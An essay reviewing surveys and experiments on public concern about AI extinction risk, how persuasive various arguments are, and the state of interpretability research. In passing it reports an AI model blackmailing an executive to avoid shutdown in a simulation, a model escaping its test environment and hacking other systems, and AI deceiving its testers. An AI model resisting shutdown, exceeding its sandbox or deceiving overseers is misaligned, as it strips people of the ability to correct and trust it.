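Since 2016, YouGov has asked Britons to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) reports that the share choosing robots or AI rose from 5% in 2016 to 7% in February 2022 and 17% in 2023. No other cause was chosen more often over the last 15 months of that period. AI was still far behind nuclear war (55%) and climate change (38%). The American figures from August 2025 are similar, at 16% for AI, 55% for nuclear war and 34% for climate change.

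However, about one in ten Britons expected human extinction in their lifetimes both before and after the rise. They seem to have changed their minds about which threats belong on the list without becoming more pessimistic overall, so we can't infer a higher p(doom) from a higher ranking.

They did become keener on precautions. 64% wanted the government to make realistic plans for threats from robots and AI, up 20 points from a year earlier and 37 points from 2016. Yet when YouGov asked people what they first thought of when AI came up, 17% mentioned its apocalyptic potential and 52% mentioned its everyday effects on things like jobs. In September 2026, YouGov summed up its latest findings in the headline *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*.

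### Settled belief or quick assent

80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* (2023) considers taking YouGov's 46% at face value. The consistency of the polls is a good reason to do so. After critics complained that the first version of the question was leading, YouGov removed an earlier mention of "profound risks", let people say that extinction by AI was impossible, and listed eight other threats alongside AI. The result was again 46%.

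Using AI doesn't seem to reassure people either. In the rebuilt poll, 63% of those who used AI tools at least somewhat often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Age may explain part of this gap, since 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Still, the worry doesn't seem to be just fear of something unfamiliar.

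The same poll also contains the best evidence that people are agreeing without much thought. YouGov first asked about the end of the human race without naming a cause, and 43% were concerned. It then asked about causes one at a time, and 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race. Anyone concerned about that should also be concerned about the human race ending, so at least 23% gave inconsistent answers. One person in ten was concerned about all nine threats, including an alien invasion. Merely naming a cause seems to create concern about it.

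In August 2025, 40% of Americans also said they didn't understand the issues around AI very much or at all. Rethink Priorities worried that its own questions might produce "pseudo-opinions", answers people make up on the spot. People's estimates fell sharply when the Forecasting Research Institute showed them the odds of other unlikely events, which suggests the worry was reasonable.

Steady poll results don't show that individual people's opinions are steady. Suppose 1,000 people have no opinion, and each has a 46% chance of answering "concerned" each time they are polled. Every poll would find about 460 of them concerned, but only about 212 (0.46 × 0.46 × 1,000) would give that answer in two polls. Pollsters would have to question the same people again months later to rule this out, but YouGov and Quinnipiac reported their trends from separate samples.

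The evidence suggests that the public's worry about AI is real but shallow. Most Americans already believe that AI could be dangerous. Far fewer think that extinction is likely within their lifetimes or that it matters more than their other problems, so most of the remaining persuasion concerns those two points. Large shares of the public could agree with a speaker like Nate Soares before he begins, as his Harvard audience did, but they would have thought about the subject much less than that audience had.

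One small experiment suggests that people don't easily give up even shallow agreement. In April 2023, YouGov randomly varied how it asked about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 57% when the question gave no arguments, 61% when it included a sentence about the technology leaders who wanted the pause, and 60% when it added that critics thought the leaders had overstated the risks and that a pause would threaten enormous benefits. The experiment included only one sentence of criticism, though, and a well-funded campaign could repeat that criticism for months.

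## Experiments that tried to change the public's mind

The public's agreement about AI is shallow, so a short argument might strengthen it and a short objection might undo it. AI Impacts tested both in its poll on arguments for AI risk, which had about 570 participants over four rounds, 500 of them in the largest round.

In the first round, a list of counterarguments followed each argument. Afterwards 21 people lowered their p(doom), 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. Many of those who lowered it said they found the argument fairly compelling. If people who change their answers are equally likely to go up or down, a split at least this uneven happens about one time in 80. AI Impacts suspected that the counterarguments had caused the drop and removed them from two later rounds, in which estimates rose overall.

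Among the 500 people in the largest round, 20% (about 100) raised their estimate, 15% (about 75) lowered it and 65% kept it the same. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide between rises and falls about 7% of the time. The ten real arguments raised the average estimate by only about 1.3 points.

The reversal isn't certain either, because the first round was small and AI Impacts didn't randomly assign people to see counterarguments or not. Still, it is a reason for caution about every experiment that presents only one side, because outside a survey, people who hear that AI could kill them also hear somebody call that nonsense. But AI Impacts never answered the counterarguments it presented, whereas an advocate in a real debate would. One reader suggested putting a response after each of them, which might cancel out the fall.

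### What the argument about music does to the rest

The small rise is harder to interpret because of the dummy argument, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music. It ranked third from bottom for raising p(doom), so two of the real arguments did worse than a text unrelated to the danger. The 1.3-point figure excludes the dummy argument, but if that argument raised estimates at all, the content of the real arguments accounts for less than the full 1.3 points.

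Eight of the ten real arguments beat the dummy text, as one would expect if arguments work, but chance could also explain this result. Each text had only about 45 readers, about 16 of whom changed their answer. If all eleven texts were equally ineffective, the dummy would still finish in the bottom three 3 times out of 11.

The ratings of how compelling people found the arguments are less reliable. All eleven texts averaged between 2 and 3 out of 5, and the dummy text, about AI and music, came third. Perhaps people only meant that AI will matter to music, which is reasonable. Either way, this is a problem for any campaign that chooses its messages by asking people which one is strongest.

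The ranking is tentative, but the arguments that raised p(doom) most were about ordinary human activity getting out of control, for instance because AI gives people catastrophic tools or speeds everything up. Arguments about AI as a new and dangerous agent, such as one that compares it to a second intelligent species, came next. The argument that AI systems are black boxes was among the weakest. This order fits the Quinnipiac poll, in which more Americans worried about people using AI to do harm than about AI acting by itself.

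The argument from expert opinion came last, although advocates often use it. A simple explanation is that the text gave 5% as an example of the probability experts assign to extinction, while the median participant had started at 11%. At least half of the readers therefore learned that experts were less worried than they were, so it was reasonable for them to lower their estimates. The result is weak evidence of how people would respond to a named expert with a much higher estimate.

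People who answered with buttons changed their answers about as often as people who typed a number. That is odd, because someone who goes from 8% to 15% stays on the same 5–25% button. Perhaps many of them weren't adjusting their first estimate but making up a new one. To include the buttons in its average, AI Impacts replaced each range with roughly its geometric mean, the square root of the two ends multiplied together. The 1–5% button becomes 2.2% and the 5–25% button becomes 11.2%, so moving from the first to the second counts as a rise of 9 points. A few such moves make a difference to the result because the whole effect is only 1.3 points.

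### News articles and videos

In December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to make people aware of threats to humanity's survival, showed real news articles and videos about AI risk to 500 American and Dutch adults. The participants were in ten groups of 50 and answered questions before and after.

Its main measure was "awareness". Participants twice ranked the events they thought could cause human extinction in the next century. The Observatory counted someone as more aware if AI appeared only on their second list, or ranked higher there than on the first. On average, 40% of people became more aware, from 26% for the weakest item to 64% for the strongest.

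This result is less impressive than it sounds, because people who have just watched a video about AI causing extinction are almost certain to think of AI when asked what causes extinction. A video about asteroids would presumably have put asteroids on the list. The scoring also counts people who moved AI down the list as unchanged, so random changes in ranking would register as increased awareness.

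The Observatory also asked a more informative question about the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century. The average answer rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, about five times the rise in AI Impacts' poll.

Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* describes a second round in April 2023, with 350 Americans and seven new items. This round added a question about how concerned people were, on a scale from 0 to 10.

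| Item | Became more aware | Rise in average probability | Rise in average concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economist* | 52% | about 8 points | 1.5 |
| CNN | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
| *Time* (Yudkowsky) | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| *Time* (Barten and Yampolskiy) | between 30% and 48% | about 4 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News article | about 30% | about 4 points | 0.9 |
| Fox News video | about 30% | about 8 points | 0.7 |

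The largest rise in probability followed Eliezer Yudkowsky's article, in which he told readers that the only way to deal with AI was to shut it down. This somewhat supports Nate Soares's belief that blunt warnings don't put people off.

The Observatory suggests that trust in the source explains much of the pattern. More than 80% of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN or *Time*, compared with about 58% for Fox News. This may be right, but the items also differed in content. The Fox video was about the White House responding to concerns about AI, and may have contained less of the argument. With 50 people per item, the margin of error on a figure like 52% is about 14 points, which is too large to distinguish the top four from one another. The Fox video's 8-point rise seems to come from big jumps by a few people, because its median moved much less than the medians for most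 other items.

The same participants were asked whether AI companies should take a six-month pause from training systems more capable than GPT-4. Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium* reports that the share who said yes rose from 24% to 39% on average. It reached 54% after the CNN and CNBC items, which both featured a professor arguing for this exact pause, but fell after Fox News coverage. People seem to have adopted the specific proposal they had just heard.

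A reader objected that the survey platform, Prolific, has an unusually liberal and educated panel, 74% of whom had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. The Observatory replied that its samples were large enough to detect big changes, but a larger sample from the same panel would be just as liberal. The panel's political skew matters more now than it did in 2023, because liberals have since become more worried about AI and conservatives haven't.

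The Observatory has kept asking Americans its listing question without showing them anything first. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share who name AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. The Observatory puts little weight on the 34% alone because some respondents answered carelessly or inconsistently. Still, the 2022 participants were probably much newer to the idea of AI as an existential risk than a similar group would be today.

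### Trials with a control group

Neither of the Observatory's rounds had a control group. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna describes an experiment that did, done for a master's degree at Oxford. It randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles about catastrophic AI. One article was frightening, one focused on promising efforts to reduce the risk, and one moved from fear to hope.

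The frightening article raised readers' assessment of the risk the most. Among its readers, 9% called the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who called it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, though the difference from the other two could be due to chance. The hopeful article's readers were also more likely to believe that regulation would work, and they found the article more credible. The frightening article increased support for a six-month pause the most.

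So advocates may need different articles depending on whether they want to alarm people or persuade them to back a regulator. Johanna tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and so asks readers to treat the results cautiously. The study also used only one article of each kind, so something other than tone might explain each article's effect.

News headlines have smaller effects. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, participants saw five headlines with short introductions, while a control group saw none. Headlines about catastrophe led people to rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, about half as large in proportion, and it could be due to chance given the number of hypotheses they tested.

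A single sentence has even less effect. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, an experiment from before the release of ChatGPT, some Americans saw a sentence about AI's promise for society and others saw one about its dangers, including the end of humanity. Support for developing AI was 59% in the first group, 55% in the second and 58% among people who saw neither. Pictures of menacing robots from films made no difference.

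Longer texts can have larger effects. In May 2024, about 3,000 Americans read either a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits, a matching article on its risks, or just a short definition of AI. They then rated AI's likely effect on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life on a seven-point scale. The article on benefits raised ratings by 0.40 points, and the one on risks lowered them by 0.80. The article on risks also increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, while the one on benefits didn't reduce it.

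Those figures may be a little too high. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article but couldn't apply the same test to those who saw only a definition, so the groups may no longer have been comparable. The article warned of risks such as surveillance, serious errors and pupils who never learn to write, and people may accept such warnings more readily than a prediction of extinction. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) found that a packet of articles on catastrophic risks made readers gloomier about AI's effect on society but had no clear effect on their views about losing control of it.

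Forecasts without an argument seem to have very little effect. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes a study by Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, who told people that transformative AI might arrive at various dates from 2026 to 2060. The earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about automation but didn't meaningfully change when they expected job losses or what they wanted the government to do.

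Campaigners' own research has moved on to testing whole narratives. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups held in July and August 2026, in which people turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to messages about AI. The narrative that worked for both liberals and conservatives started with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then described an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, and only then turned to future catastrophe. But a dial test measures whether people like a message as they hear it, so it can't show whether they believe it a week later.

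### What makes a conversation persuade

These texts had small effects compared with those of chatbots on belief in conspiracy theories. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. A chatbot then argued against it over several turns. In their second experiment, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 on a 100-point scale, compared with a drop of 1.4 points among people who talked to a chatbot about an unrelated topic.

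To find out why this works, they changed one feature of the conversation at a time in their first experiment.

| Version | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 10.9 points |
| Chatbot informs and doesn't try to persuade | 11.6 points |
| Chatbot keeps its replies short | 13.8 points |
| Participants know it will try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| Participants are told it is a debate | 11.9 points |
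| Chatbot persuades without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 points |

Only the last version clearly did worse. In that version, the chatbot still told people that their theory was false, but it used stories, metaphors and appeals to empathy instead of evidence. The experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points, so the other features may still have small effects.

In the second experiment, reading a single message that the chatbot had written in reply to the person's own reasons had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation. So reading can work nearly as well as talking, provided that the text answers the particular reader, which a newspaper article can't do. The Observatory found that longer articles raised awareness more, but it compared different articles. Costello and colleagues provide better evidence about length because they varied it deliberately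 while keeping the task the same.

These results transfer only partly to AI risk. Conspiracy theories are mostly about past events, so records, photographs and measurements bear on each of the believer's reasons. Predictions about AI concern the future, for which no such records exist. A chatbot can use evidence to correct someone who thinks that programmers decide everything an AI does, and it can document what AI systems have done in tests. But in the podcast study by Koçak and colleagues, only 19% of the root disagreements about existential risk were about present facts. Most were about causes and forecasts, where the evidence is much less direct.

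Persuading people that AI is a catastrophic risk also means talking them into an unusual belief, while Costello and colleagues' experiment only shows that a chatbot can talk people out of one. Their participants had a definite belief and had just written down their reasons for it, which gave the chatbot something to rebut. Many people who aren't worried about AI have no theory of why it is safe, though they may be easier to persuade than a committed conspiracy theorist.

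Conversations can also change opinions that facts don't settle. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, had a chatbot argue against people's existing position on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. One conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points in a hypothetical referendum on paying $1,500 a month. The chatbot moved supporters away from the policy more than it moved opponents towards it. This supports the suspicion that a chatbot like Mikhail Samin's could argue either side.

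In a more realistic test, another group used a chatbot for whatever they liked for eight weeks. It had instructions to slip in arguments about basic income when the subject came up naturally. The group's attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth as much. Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to create openings, but 40% of these users still never had a conversation that mentioned the policy. That only partly explains the small effect, because if those users were unaffected, the average effect on the rest was still only about 0.06. A passing remark seems to change attitudes far less than a conversation about the subject.

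### How long the effects last

Most of these studies took their final measurement within minutes. The Observatory suggested that about half of such effects tend to last, but it was citing research on other subjects. The best direct evidence on whether concern about AI risk lasts is still Scott Alexander's 2016 experiment with his blog's readers, in which about two-thirds of the increase in concern remained after a month.

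Velez and colleagues have a newer figure from a side experiment about social media. They paid people to discuss social media with either a chatbot that secretly favoured it or one that gave a balanced view. The favourable chatbot moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and about 60% of that effect (0.101) remained three weeks later. The margin of error on the later figure runs from about 0.02 to 0.18, so the effect may have faded almost entirely or not at all.

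The two studies had reasonably similar results, which suggest that a bit more than half of an effect lasts three or four weeks. If the same is true of the Observatory's first round, roughly 4 of the 6.8 points would remain. No participant in either study had to defend the new opinion to a sceptical friend, and neither study shows how much of the effect is left after a year. A single article probably matters less than whether people keep coming across the subject.

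### Why the Harvard talk seemed to do more

Soares's talk at Harvard raised the average estimate by about 6 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for AI Impacts' arguments. Comparing points can mislead, because the same argument should move someone who starts at 50% by more points than someone who starts at 5%. The last column of the table shows how much the odds (the chance of catastrophe divided by the chance of no catastrophe) rose. The odds figures are rough because they come from group averages.

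| | What people saw | Average before | Rise | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | One short argument | 24% | 1.3 points | 1.07 |
| Existential Risk Observatory, 2022 | One article or video | 13.5% | 6.8 points | 1.6 |
| Kestin and Soares | About an hour of talk and questions | 50.5% | 6.4 points | 1.3 |

The Observatory's participants were alone at their computers and changed their views at least as much as the Harvard audience did, so an effect of this size doesn't require a live speaker. AI Impacts is the exception, and the obvious reason is that it gave people so little to read. A paragraph has room to state an argument, but not to give examples or answer the reader's first objection.

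Familiarity probably matters too. Hardly any of the Observatory's participants in December 2022 named AI as a possible cause of extinction before they saw an article about it, and at Harvard, scores rose by 12 points among people who had heard only a little about the subject. The Harvard audience also heard counterarguments, which turned the effect negative in AI Impacts' first round. Soares was there to answer them, which may explain the difference.

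Part of the Harvard rise may come from how Kestin and Soares measured it. They offered only wide ranges of answers and told people to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded. That assumption rules out one of the most common reasons for optimism, that governments will step in. Someone who accepted the argument but trusted governments to act could give a higher number in the Harvard study but not in the other two.

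The biggest difference is the audience. AI Impacts and the Observatory paid strangers to take part, while the Harvard audience chose to spend an evening hearing about human extinction. People who make that effort are rare, and they are likely to pay close attention and may be more willing to be convinced. A campaign that relied on hour-long talks would mostly reach people who were already interested. The chatbot users who went eight weeks without the subject coming up are probably more like the rest of the public.

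## Whether saying that nobody understands AI makes people think it dangerous

Many people who warn about AI start with how developers make it. The second chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is titled "Grown, Not Crafted", and the book's online notes, *Resources for Chapter 2*, discuss why modern AI is not "just another machine". An article about the book in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lists how AI is made among the core sources of danger. When the host of the podcast *Clearer Thinking* asked Nate Soares for the basic argument that AI will kill everyone, Soares began by saying that AIs are "grown rather than crafted", a bit like an organism.

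AI companies also admit that they can't fully explain their own models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that outsiders are often "surprised and alarmed" to learn this, and that they are right to be concerned. This is his impression of the people he talks to, so it doesn't show that most people would be alarmed, even if alarm is justified.

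### From "not understood" to "dangerous"

Grace, Young and Hart (2024), in *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes*, set out the reasoning in four steps. Humans have so far developed technology largely by understanding how it works. AI developers instead repeatedly modify a random system until it behaves as they want, so they don't understand the mechanisms it uses. Systems like that are more likely to have consequences nobody wanted. If the systems are powerful, those consequences may be catastrophic.

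The word "may" in the last step hides several further assumptions. Spelled out, the argument needs something like this:

1. Nobody understands the mechanisms inside modern AI systems.
2. Systems that nobody understands are more likely to do things nobody wanted.
3. Future AI systems will be powerful enough to do enormous harm.
4. Some of the things nobody wanted will be harmful on that scale, for instance because a system pursues a goal that conflicts with human survival.
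5. Tests won't reveal the problem beforehand.
6. People won't be able to stop or correct the system afterwards.

Only the first premise describes what people know about AI today. Someone can fully accept it and still think that AI will stay too weak to threaten everyone, or that people will notice trouble in time. Advocates usually add the other premises without saying so. On the podcast, Soares went straight from AIs being grown to AIs doing "things nobody asked for and nobody wanted", and said that developers have very little ability to make them care about good things. That is a claim about control, and it doesn't follow from ignorance alone, since breeders changed the temperament of dogs long before anybody knew about genes.

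Not understanding AI matters most for the premise about testing. Amodei compares looking for deception in a system's outward behaviour to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. If developers could read the system's mechanisms, they could check whether it had learned to deceive people, but they can't, so they lack that safeguard. So even if this ignorance creates no danger itself, it makes an existing danger harder to find.

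The lack of understanding also makes the danger harder to prove. Amodei notes that nobody can catch a model "red-handed" having power-hungry thoughts, which leaves theoretical arguments that some people find compelling and others laughable. He sympathises with both reactions. If an advocate says that nobody knows what is going on inside these systems, a listener can reasonably ask how the advocate knows that it is something bad.

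### What medicines suggest

Grace and colleagues give drug development as a counterexample, since it often proceeds by trial and error with little knowledge of how the drugs work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. AI Impacts makes a similar point about biological products, which people have used and improved without deep understanding. Amodei says our lack of understanding of AI is essentially unprecedented in the history of technology, but in a footnote he lists economies among the things people understand in principle but not in detail.

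These examples are a good answer to anyone who thinks that "not understood" means "dangerous". They are a weaker answer to the full argument, because doctors rely on trials, not on ignorance being harmless. A trial works because a pill can't change its effects once the trial is over. If the pill turns out to be harmful anyway, the harm is limited to the people who take it, and regulators can withdraw it. An AI system might behave differently after testing, and a sufficiently capable one might resist withdrawal. Whether AI resembles medicine therefore depends on whether it can be reliably tested and corrected. People who agreed entirely about how little anyone understands AI would still disagree about that.

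The reply that "we didn't understand aspirin either" may even help advocates, because drug companies must test a new drug extensively before they sell it.

Grace and colleagues' other objection is harder to answer. Even if poorly understood systems go wrong more often, that doesn't show how badly they go wrong. If a technology had a one in a billion chance of killing everyone when well understood, and not understanding it made this a hundred times more likely, the chance would still be only one in ten million. An advocate needs separate reasons to think the starting figure is high.

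### How much researchers can now explain

In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares compare modern AI with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. They write that Deep Blue's engineers could have explained every number in the program. They think interpretability research has produced less than a thousandth of that understanding for modern AI, though they admit they didn't calculate this figure.

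They also describe a success. AI models used to say that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at a lab called Transluce looked inside a small model as it made this mistake and found activity associated with dates, the 9/11 attacks and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activity for dates and verses, the model got the answer right. Yudkowsky applauded the work, but noted that such a mistake would have been trivial to fix in a five-line program.

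Much of the recent research into how AI works concerns neurons, the small units in a network that each combine many inputs into one number. Researchers had hoped that each neuron would respond to one recognisable thing, but many seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so researchers trained second networks, called sparse autoencoders, to separate the concepts. In May 2025, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, a commentary in AI Frontiers, argued that years of effort had failed to provide insight into how AI behaves.

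In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that explanations built from ordinary neurons can be as compact as those built from the concepts that autoencoders find. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made a much stronger claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, he estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

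Research from Anthropic in November suggests the same. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron makes the model more likely to write "John" both when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems to have two unrelated functions if you look only at which prompts activate it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they report that neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training has put into a model. They also found that most of the methods they tested for making models forget hazardous knowledge seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

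However, labelling a model's parts is far from understanding what they do together. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model needs to predict each token (a word or part of a word) almost as well as the full model does. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. If 3% of those 286,000 were unexplained, producing a single token would involve about 8,600 neurons that nobody could explain. Researchers would also have to work out how all the labelled neurons combine.

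Some of the labels may be wrong too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that several common methods produce plausible explanations even for untrained networks made of random numbers. To guard against this, the companion paper to Cammarata and his colleagues' work, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), includes comparisons with random directions in the network and checks whether its descriptions predict when a neuron will fire. But another critic, testingthewaters (2026), points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques work on those companies' private models, and recalls that interpretability was supposed to help people anticipate harmful behaviour.

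"Nobody understands AI" is less true than it was in 2023. Researchers can say what many parts of a model respond to, and they can sometimes trace how it reached a particular answer. But this work doesn't show that they can inspect a model and rule out dangerous behaviour in a situation nobody has tried. The argument that AI is dangerous depends only on this narrower claim, because it concerns the situations that testing hasn't covered.

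The difference matters for persuasion because the broad claim is easier to attack. In 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem, and it later told the British Parliament the same. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false. One of the firm's partners later conceded that it was. The firm opposed strict rules and evidently thought the claim that nobody understands AI was worth rebutting. Today it could cite Cammarata's 90%, and an advocate would need several minutes to explain why that figure doesn't settle the matter.

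### Why a mystery might alarm people, or might not

The framing could work partly because it would surprise listeners, if an advocate can get it across. In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott observes that people tend to assume human-made objects are comprehensible, which makes the opacity of language models hard to convey. Advocates can also quote the AI companies themselves, so listeners needn't trust a campaigner. The framing also corrects a mistake, since some people who disagreed with the 2023 statement on extinction told Rethink Priorities that programmers decide everything an AI does.

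But people can be surprised that nobody understands AI without being frightened by it. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg compares training a language model to growing a tomato plant. You water it and weed around it, but you have no idea how it works. The comparison explains the first premise, that nobody understands AI, very well, but it doesn't give people a reason to think AI is dangerous.

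Listeners may also hear "nobody understands it" as "I don't understand it". Most people don't understand their phones either, and are used to relying on experts who do. Others think that a chatbot looks up its answers like a search engine, so the claim that nobody understands it makes little sense to them. They would first need to hear how training works, which takes longer than saying "grown, not crafted".

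Telling people that even its makers can't explain AI might make them keener to use it, if they are drawn to it because it seems magical. In 2025, Tully and colleagues linked low AI literacy with both a sense that AI is magical and a greater willingness to use it. But people can be keen to use AI and still fear where it is heading. In YouGov's 2023 poll, people who used AI tools were more worried about extinction than those who never did. If explaining how AI works makes it seem less magical, people may be less eager to use it but also less inclined to believe that it could take over the world.

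There is little direct evidence. The black-box argument was among the least persuasive in AI Impacts' poll, but each text in the poll was short and had few readers.

### The New York University experiment

In a larger experiment with longer readings, Hou and colleagues tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it. Between January and May 2026, they recruited 900 Americans with no background in computer science, of whom 815 remained after a reading test. Each person answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages taken from three published articles.

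Hou and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of five packets. Two were about language models and two about recommendation systems, such as the software that suggests films on Netflix. For each subject, one packet described AI in human terms and the other avoided them. The fifth packet contained explicit warnings: an overview of catastrophic risks, a newspaper article about Geoffrey Hinton's fears, and Anthropic's account of a simulation in which its model Claude tried to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down.

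Both language-model packets included the mystery framing, the claim that nobody fully understands these models. The human-like version used the words "how they think and make the decisions they do", where the plain version used "the mechanisms behind them".

The human-like wording made little difference. Hou and colleagues compared the two wordings on 13 measures, including whom people blame when AI causes harm and whether it will replace doctors. They used Bayes factors, which show how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. With both subjects combined, the results supported the hypothesis that wording has no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other. On AI's overall effect on society, for example, the data were about eight times as likely if wording had no effect as if it had one. But they were looking for effects of around half a point on a five-point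 scale, so the wording may still have a much smaller effect.

The warnings had a clear effect. The table shows average changes on three of the measures, all on five-point scales.

| Packet | Readers | AI is good for society | Safety testing works | Humans could lose control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | 175 | +0.13 | +0.18 | −0.29 |
| Language models, plain wording | 162 | +0.13 | +0.27 | −0.41 |
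| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | 191 | +0.10 | +0.16 | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | 190 | +0.05 | +0.13 | −0.69 |
| Explicit warnings | 97 | −0.40 | −0.32 | −0.14 |

People who read the warnings thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing, while those who read that nobody fully understands language models were slightly more positive about both. Taken alone, this would suggest that telling people nobody understands AI doesn't alarm them.

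In the last column, agreement fell in every group, even among people who had just read about blackmail, because the statements after the reading were harder to accept than those before it. People first considered whether humans may become overly reliant on AI, and after the reading they considered whether humans may become unable to turn it off. Comparing a group's answers before and after the reading is therefore uninformative, which is probably why Hou and colleagues found no clear effect of the warnings on this measure.

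Comparing the groups avoids the problem, since they all answered the same questions. Agreement that humans could lose control fell by about 0.35 points among people who read about language models and by about 0.72 among people who read about recommendation systems. So the language-model readers ended up about 0.37 points more inclined to agree than the recommendation-system readers, and readers of the warnings about 0.58 points more. Hou and colleagues didn't analyse this comparison. If answers varied as much in the other groups as among readers of the warnings, the margin of error on the 0.37 is about 0.12.

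We can't tell from the experiment whether the mystery framing caused this difference, because the two subjects differ in many other ways. Someone who has just read about film recommendations has little reason to imagine an AI that nobody can switch off. One of the later statements was that AI may increasingly act in ways that are "not fully understood by anyone". The language-model readers had more or less just read this, so they could have been repeating it. But for that statement to explain the whole difference, agreement with it would have had to differ by about 1.1 points, because it was one of three.

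Other parts of the language-model packets may have pushed people's answers up or down. In one, an announcement of a new model, OpenAI boasted that the model's score on a safety test had risen from 22 to 84, which could easily explain the greater faith in safety testing. The article about the mystery also quoted a researcher asking what use a very fast car is if its steering wheel is shaky, so readers got a hint of danger along with the message that nobody understands AI.

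To test this cleanly, researchers could give everyone the same article about language models, but delete the sentences saying that nobody understands the models from half the copies. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 points would take about 770 readers for each version if answers about AI's effect on society varied as much as they did here.

Unlike the mystery framing, the packet of warnings gave readers most of the reasons why not understanding AI might be dangerous. It described systems whose goals drift, that deceive people and that try to avoid being shut down.

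### The complaint that such language mystifies

Another criticism of this way of talking, summarised by Hou and colleagues, is that human-like language can lead people to overestimate what AI can do and to trust it with decisions it shouldn't make. The linguist Emily Bender has criticised the word "hallucination" for a chatbot's false statements, because it suggests that the program perceives things. Nanna Inie, Bender and a co-author have argued for replacing such terms with more accurate ones.

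The criticism applies to some ways of saying that nobody understands AI. Saying that nobody knows how an AI "thinks" assumes that it thinks. Comparing AI development to growing an organism leaves out the company that chose the training data, decided the system was good enough and put it on sale. A listener could end up wondering about a strange new creature instead of asking what the company had tested.

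The experiment provides only limited support for the worry about public opinion. Human-like wording didn't noticeably change whether people blamed the user, the developer or the AI itself, and even before reading anything, people held the AI least responsible on average. An earlier study by Inie, Bender and others also found that human-like descriptions had no overall effect on trust in AI products. But both studies measured immediate reactions, and people meet this language every day for years. The critics' point about accuracy also doesn't depend on the surveys, since a description can be misleading without changing anyone's opinion.

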